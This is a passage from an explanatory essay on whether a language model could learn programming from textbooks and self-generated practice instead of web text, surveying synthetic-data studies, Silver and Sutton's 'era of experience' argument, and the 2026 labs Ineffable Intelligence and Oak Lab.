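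Chai searched the training sessions and found none of the test problems' descriptions or accepted repairs. So a model can learn to repair simple bugs without general web text, provided it has enough sessions in which agents do so. But those agents run on web-pretrained models, and each session contains code and English that such a model wrote and shows how it searches a project and tests a change. Chai's models had no teacher during training, but they learned from other models' work, much as phi-1 did from GPT-3.5's exercises. Textbooks contain almost no such sessions, so a learner limited to them would have to produce its own by working on real or invented projects.

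### Making practice material from a few books

A language model learns little from reading a text once, which is a problem if it has only a shelf of textbooks to learn from. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) estimate that a model has to train on hundreds or thousands of different statements of a fact to learn it. They tested a remedy on 265 articles and stories totaling 1.3 million tokens, about as much text as six or seven textbooks.

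The researchers had GPT-4 list the main people, things and ideas in each document, then write new passages about how pairs of them were connected. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items, so a document with 30 items has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, each of which can be the subject of a passage. They trained Llama 3 8B on the resulting several hundred million tokens, then asked it multiple-choice questions about the documents, which it could not see during the test.

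| Llama 3 8B after training on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.5% |
| The original documents | 38.1% |
| The passages written by GPT-4 | 56.2% |

Training on the original documents did not help, so plain reading may do little for a learner with only a few books. Programming textbooks have an advantage on common topics such as loops, which many authors have explained in their own words and with their own examples. But they might contain only one explanation of an unusual library, and the learner would have to write its own variations on it. In the experiment, GPT-4 wrote the variations for Llama. A beginner working alone would write many false statements, although it could run any code they contained and discard the passages that were wrong.

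*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can learn a procedure from its definition alone. The researchers trained models on the source code of two groups of small programs, but included examples of inputs and outputs for only one group. The models could often work out the outputs of programs in the other group, especially if they went through the steps in writing. Training on the code worked much better than training on an English description of the same procedure.

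This result is more encouraging for learning from textbooks than the Kalamang results were, since it suggests that a model can learn from a definition without an example of its use. It also suggests that the code listings in a programming book may be more useful to a model than the paragraphs around them. However, the models in the experiment could already read code, and a model trained only on textbooks would need the paragraphs, or at least the examples, to learn to do that.

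A model can also learn from a book by turning it into questions. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The same model then acts as the solver and has to answer without seeing the document. The proposer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time. Using documents gives the proposer new subjects and bases its answers on human writing, which helps reduce the repetition and invented answers found in other self-play systems. The method raised scores by an average of 8.9% on mathematics tests and 9.8% on general reasoning tests.

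In programming, a learner could check what the book says by running code. A page on Python's `range` function might lead to the question of which numbers `range(2, 10, 3)` produces, and running it would give 2, 5 and 8. The models in SPICE could already read and reason well, so the experiment doesn't show how early in training a learner could begin to ask itself useful questions.

Luo and colleagues had to solve a related problem when they taught TypewriterLM to answer questions, because ordinary training examples would have introduced modern language and ideas. They started with the answers, each of which used only words from a passage in an old book and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". A model then wrote a question that the passage would answer well. After making 1,000 pairs this way, they trained their own pre-1913 model to write the questions and ended up with 287,860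 pairs.

The same method suits programming textbooks because they are full of working programs that could serve as the answers. A model only has to write the question, which is usually easier than writing the program. Luo and colleagues still used Claude Opus to write the first 1,000 questions and another modern model to discard the bad ones. A textbook supplies its own first set, because many of its exercises come with solutions. To judge new questions, the learner could try to write the program again from each one and run both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, either the question is unclear or the learner has made a mistake, and it can work on fixing either one.

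## Experience alone or human text first: the argument among researchers, 2024 to 2026

A learner that turns a book's pages into questions and its listings into exercises learns roughly as a careful student does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that comparison in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He worried that developers would run out of text. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and he estimated that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held only about 30 trillion without duplicates. Public code on GitHub came to a few trillion. Developers could train on the same text repeatedly, but he cited research in which the gains shrank quickly after 16 passes.

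That limit would be severe for a model trained only on textbooks. Sixteen passes over a thousand programming textbooks would total 3.2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining mix for the small model OPEN-1B.

### Reading slowly

Aschenbrenner argued that models read poorly. In training, a model in effect skims a dense mathematics textbook at great speed, and a person who did the same would learn little. A student reads a couple of pages, thinks about them, discusses them with friends, tries a problem, fails, and tries again until the idea makes sense. He thought much of the work on synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning was an attempt to let models learn this way.

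The essay also assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a student who spent 200 hours on a 200,000-token book would think about 1.2 million tokens, or six for every token in the book. By comparison, when GPT-4 wrote passages about 265 articles and stories to train Llama 3 8B, it produced a few hundred times as much text as the originals contained.

However, the student in the comparison already knows English and has lived in the world for years. Aschenbrenner was writing about models that had already trained on much of the internet. His other example was AlphaGo, which gained a foundation by imitating human experts and then became superhuman by playing itself millions of times. For language models, web pretraining was the first step, and he did not propose to skip it. He wrote that finding the equivalent of the second step was a key research problem.

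Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which became standard in 2025, is the closest thing so far to that second step, but it gives the learner much less guidance than AlphaGo Zero had. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang explains that tree search suggests a better move at every turn, whereas a language model's training has to work out which of 100,000 or more tokens earned the reward. A 150-move game gave AlphaGo Zero 150 improved sets of move probabilities to copy, as well as the result. A long coding session may end in a single pass or fail, and the basic reward rule then gives every token equal credit or blame, including the useless ones. This is another reason to start a beginner on very short programs, where one result covers only a few dozen tokens.

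Aschenbrenner admitted that progress might stall if nobody solved the problem. It has not stalled so far, and the models that kept improving learned first from human text and then from experience, in the order he described.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, predicted that learning from experience would overtake learning from human data. By experience they meant data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing the results.

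Silver and Sutton gave two reasons why human data would not be enough. In mathematics, coding and science, developers had used up, or soon would use up, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. Existing text also lacks theorems and inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Silver and Sutton did not think synthetic data solved the problem, because a learner soon outgrows any fixed method of generating it. Phi-1's exercises came from such a method, but in Self-play SWE-RL the bug-maker trained alongside the solver, so its method was not fixed.

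Silver and Sutton's argument about rewards is the most relevant to programming. If an expert reads two programs and picks the better one, the learner is rewarded for what looks good to the expert, and it can never discover a method that the expert undervalues. They wanted "grounded rewards", which measure consequences. Running a program and checking its output is a simple case, and they noted that coding agents were increasingly relying on it.

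They also conceded that the reinforcement learning systems that mastered Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 never moved from closed games with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They accepted that researchers had turned to human data because it covered an enormous range of tasks, and that a system maximising one fixed signal is not an assistant people can direct to whatever they want.

As a remedy, they propose a second neural network that sets the reward. It would take in the agent's interactions with the user and its environment, choose the signals that matter for the user's goal, and adjust the choice when the user is dissatisfied. For a request to help somebody learn Spanish, the reward might be that person's exam results. If a shopkeeper asked for a simpler web page, it might combine the share of visitors who complete an order with the shopkeeper's own opinion. This could work for a system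 with real customers, but a textbook-only learner practising on an isolated computer has no visitors to count, so its grounded rewards would come only from running code.

Both of the main examples of learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's essay began with human text. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof started with around 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. Before that, its network had trained on public code and mathematics. The other example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, started from a pretrained base model. These results are good evidence that practice helps a model that has already learned from human text, but they give little evidence about whether practice could replace that text.

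In a footnote, Silver and Sutton add that experience and human data are not exact opposites. A dog learns entirely from experience, and that experience includes people. By the same reasoning, a learner that reads a book, tries what it describes and observes the result might also count as learning from experience. The essay's position is therefore compatible with a textbook-only learner. Silver's company took a stricter view a year later.

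In discussing safety, David Silver and Richard Sutton suggest in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that the slowness of the physical world may limit how fast systems that learn from experience improve, since a drug trial cannot finish overnight. This limit is unusually weak for code, because a short program runs in milliseconds and a learner could gain programming experience about as fast as its computers allowed. They also warn that systems further removed from human data may be harder to interpret. That would be a practical problem in a machine that programs, because other people have to maintain its code.

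### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. SiliconANGLE reported in *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) that the company raised $1.1 billion in April. This was Europe's largest seed round, a start-up's first major investment. Lightspeed and Sequoia led it, and Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund also took part.

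The company's plan goes well beyond the 2025 essay. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write for Sequoia that the "superlearner" will discover all knowledge through its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills, with "No pre-training. No imitation." Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* adds that the system should eventually rediscover humanity's greatest inventions, including language and mathematics. Both accounts were written by investors to explain why they invested. The description closest to programming is in Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence*, which says the system will learn by interacting with "engineering environments".

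In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to fossil fuel, a wonderful shortcut that will run out, and self-taught systems to renewable energy. In his thought experiment, a language model released when everyone believed the Earth was flat would keep that error if it could not interact with the world, however much it improved its own code.

The thought experiment is a strong objection to learning from text alone, but a much weaker one to learning from books with a computer. Suppose an old programming book teaches `print "hello"`, which worked in Python 2. Python 3 rejects it with a syntax error, so the learner discovers the mistake on the first attempt. The learner can check statements about what a piece of code does by running it. Advice such as "keep functions short" is harder to check, because the benefit appears only when somebody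 has to change the program months later.

By the summer, Ineffable had chosen Google as its infrastructure partner and planned to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In September it named six "cofounders", Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, was to run reinforcement learning. Oh, Chris Apps and Wojciech Czarnecki had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they have seen how badly its agents played when DeepMind took away the human games.

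No technical result from Ineffable was publicly known by early December 2026. Its funding and staff show that experienced people take the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works.

### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's opinion that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab wants to build an agent that keeps learning while it works and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, whereas a single data-centre graphics processor can draw 700 watts.

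Sutton and Javed explain their reasons in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence.

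The hypothesis matters little for short programs, because a Python interpreter's output is correct by definition rather than a simulation of the correct answer. It matters more once a program has users, unreliable networks and libraries that change every few months, none of which a learner could fully reproduce on its own computer. The objection to synthetic data also applies more to Phi-1, which learned from text that another model had generated, mistakes included, than to Absolute Zero, which got the answers to its problems by running code.

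Oak Lab's interest in continual learning matters for any learner that reads first and practises afterwards. Neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they train on new material, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A textbook-only learner might gradually forget what it read during millions of exercises, much as the Diplomacy program DNVI drifted away from the human games it had started from. Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, which regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units to random values so that the network can keep learning new things. Retaining old abilities is a somewhat different problem. Oak Lab, like Ineffable, had no publicly known technical result by early December.

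### What a Python interpreter cannot teach

In Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues also want software agents to learn mainly from their own activity, and they doubt that dependence on human-curated data can continue indefinitely. But they call some self-play results that use almost no outside data both impressive and implausible. They argue that such a system cannot gain knowledge beyond the fixed rules of its environment and what the model already knew. In their thought experiment, a person who interacts only with a Python interpreter could learn every intricacy of Python, but not the far larger body of knowledge in real projects that nobody could infer from how Python works.

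Some important knowledge follows from the rules. Somebody with enough time and no books could discover that deleting items from a list while looping over it skips some of them, or that repeatedly halving a sorted list is a fast way to search it. But nobody could work out that web servers use the number 404 for a missing page, that a particular bank writes the day before the month, or that Django's function for checking a user's login details is called `authenticate`, because people chose these conventions and could have chosen others. Self-play in Diplomacy failed to find human conventions for the same reason.

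The Python interpreter in the thought experiment comes with a large standard library that people wrote. One of its modules gives the phrase "Not Found" for the code 404, and the command `help()` prints pages of documentation. A curious person would find all this, but only if they could read English. A strictly rules-only learner would have to do without the library as well.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Planning in LLMs* similarly asks where the new data or extra computation would come from in any scheme for self-play with language models. In Go, the rules generate an immense tree of positions, and the computation spent searching it improves the network. A language model that only receives feedback from another language model has no such tree. In programming, an interpreter supplies extra computation by working out exactly what each program does, but it supplies no facts about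 web servers or banks.

Books fill much of that gap. Any introduction to web programming explains the code 404, and database books cover date formats and naming conventions. Books leave out the internal details of a particular company's software, but new graduates don't know those either and learn them on the job by reading the code. Models can do something similar, as Qwen3-Max did when it used the documentation and an interpreter to solve most of the Cangjie problems it was given. But Qwen3-Max already knew how to program and read technical documents, and a textbook-only learner would have had little practice reading large amounts of unfamiliar code.

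Wei and colleagues' argument is therefore nearly conclusive against a learner that is given only the rules and is meant to do professional work. It does not apply to small programs written by a learner that also has books. On large projects, that learner's difficulty is less a lack of facts than a lack of skill in finding them.

### Understanding what somebody wants

People usually describe the programs they want in ordinary language. For example, someone might ask a programmer to "remove the duplicate customers from this list". Two customers can share a name, and one customer can appear twice under different spellings. A verifier can check whichever rule the programmer chooses, but choosing a sensible rule depends on knowing what customers are. A system trained only by self-play would lack that knowledge and could not interpret the request.

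Self-play SWE-RL shows that a model's understanding of English currently comes from pretraining. Wei and colleagues decided against having the model write English descriptions of its bugs, because a program cannot easily judge the quality of free text. The solver practised on bugs specified only by tests, yet it got better at repairing bugs described in English. The researchers attribute the gain purely to better skill at writing code that passes tests.

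A superlearner with no human data would face the problem in full. Its investors expect it to rediscover language. Humans did something similar when they invented language with nobody to imitate, but that took a very long time and produced thousands of different languages. Even if a machine invented a language that worked well, it would almost certainly not be English, as the Diplomacy researchers pointed out about their own agents. The superlearner might become an excellent programmer but be unable to understand what people asked it to write.

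Silver and Sutton would presumably reply that people can be part of the environment, so the system could learn English by talking to them. It might get enough conversation this way. If a million people each had ten exchanges a day with the system, it would have as many exchanges in three days as AlphaGo Zero had games in its 40-day run. But it would be hard to find a million people willing to talk every day to something that does not yet understand them.

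Textbooks offer a much easier way to learn to follow requests in English, because programming exercises pair a description with a program that satisfies it. The version of AlphaCode without pretraining learned to follow contest problems from such pairs, though it had millions of human solutions. Books also contain some of the everyday knowledge that people leave out of their requests. For example, a database textbook will usually warn against using names to identify customers.

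The remaining weakness is that textbook English is careful and complete, while real requests are often neither. Phi-1, which learned from clean exercises, did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes. Practice could help if the learner rewrote its exercises in careless language and checked that it still produced the same program. However, it could not learn from its books which details people tend to leave out. The books need not all be about programming, and novels, letters and newspapers would teach it more about people, but each addition would bring the learner closer to ordinary pretraining.

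### Why so few groups try

Anyone who wants a good programming model can avoid these difficulties by using web pretraining, which already works. Collections such as The Stack v3 are public, and developers give away capable base models, including the Qwen models used in many of the self-play experiments. A company would gain nothing commercially by discarding these and training from textbooks alone. Even Silver, who compares human data to fossil fuel, concedes that the data was an amazing shortcut.

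The best reason to train without human text would be evidence that it limits how capable a system can become. AlphaGo Zero did overtake AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, but the two also differed in design, so the cause is uncertain. Evidence from language models now points against such a limit, since systems that began with web text and then went through reinforcement learning have produced mathematics that no person had found before. These results are consistent with Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation "in isolation" would probably not reach superhuman ability in many important areas, because the systems also learned from reward. But they weaken the case for leaving out human text altogether.

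A learner trained only on textbooks fits neither camp. Ineffable has the money for an unusual experiment, but its plan excludes books as well as the web. Most other developers train on books and see no reason to leave out other text. The groups that have come closest, by training talkie on pre-1931 text or training models only on recordings of coding agents, were studying other questions.

Computing power is not the main obstacle, at least for a small model. Phi-1's pretraining took less than four days on eight graphics processors, and 16 passes over a thousand textbooks would involve about a fifteenth as much text. Practice would take more computation. If the learner succeeded once in 1,100 attempts, as Qwen 3 4B did when it began writing Fortran, and each attempt took 500 tokens, a million successes would require about 550 billion tokens. That is somewhat more than OPEN-1B's pretraining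 mix, though the success rate should rise as the learner improves. A well-equipped university laboratory could consider an experiment of that size.
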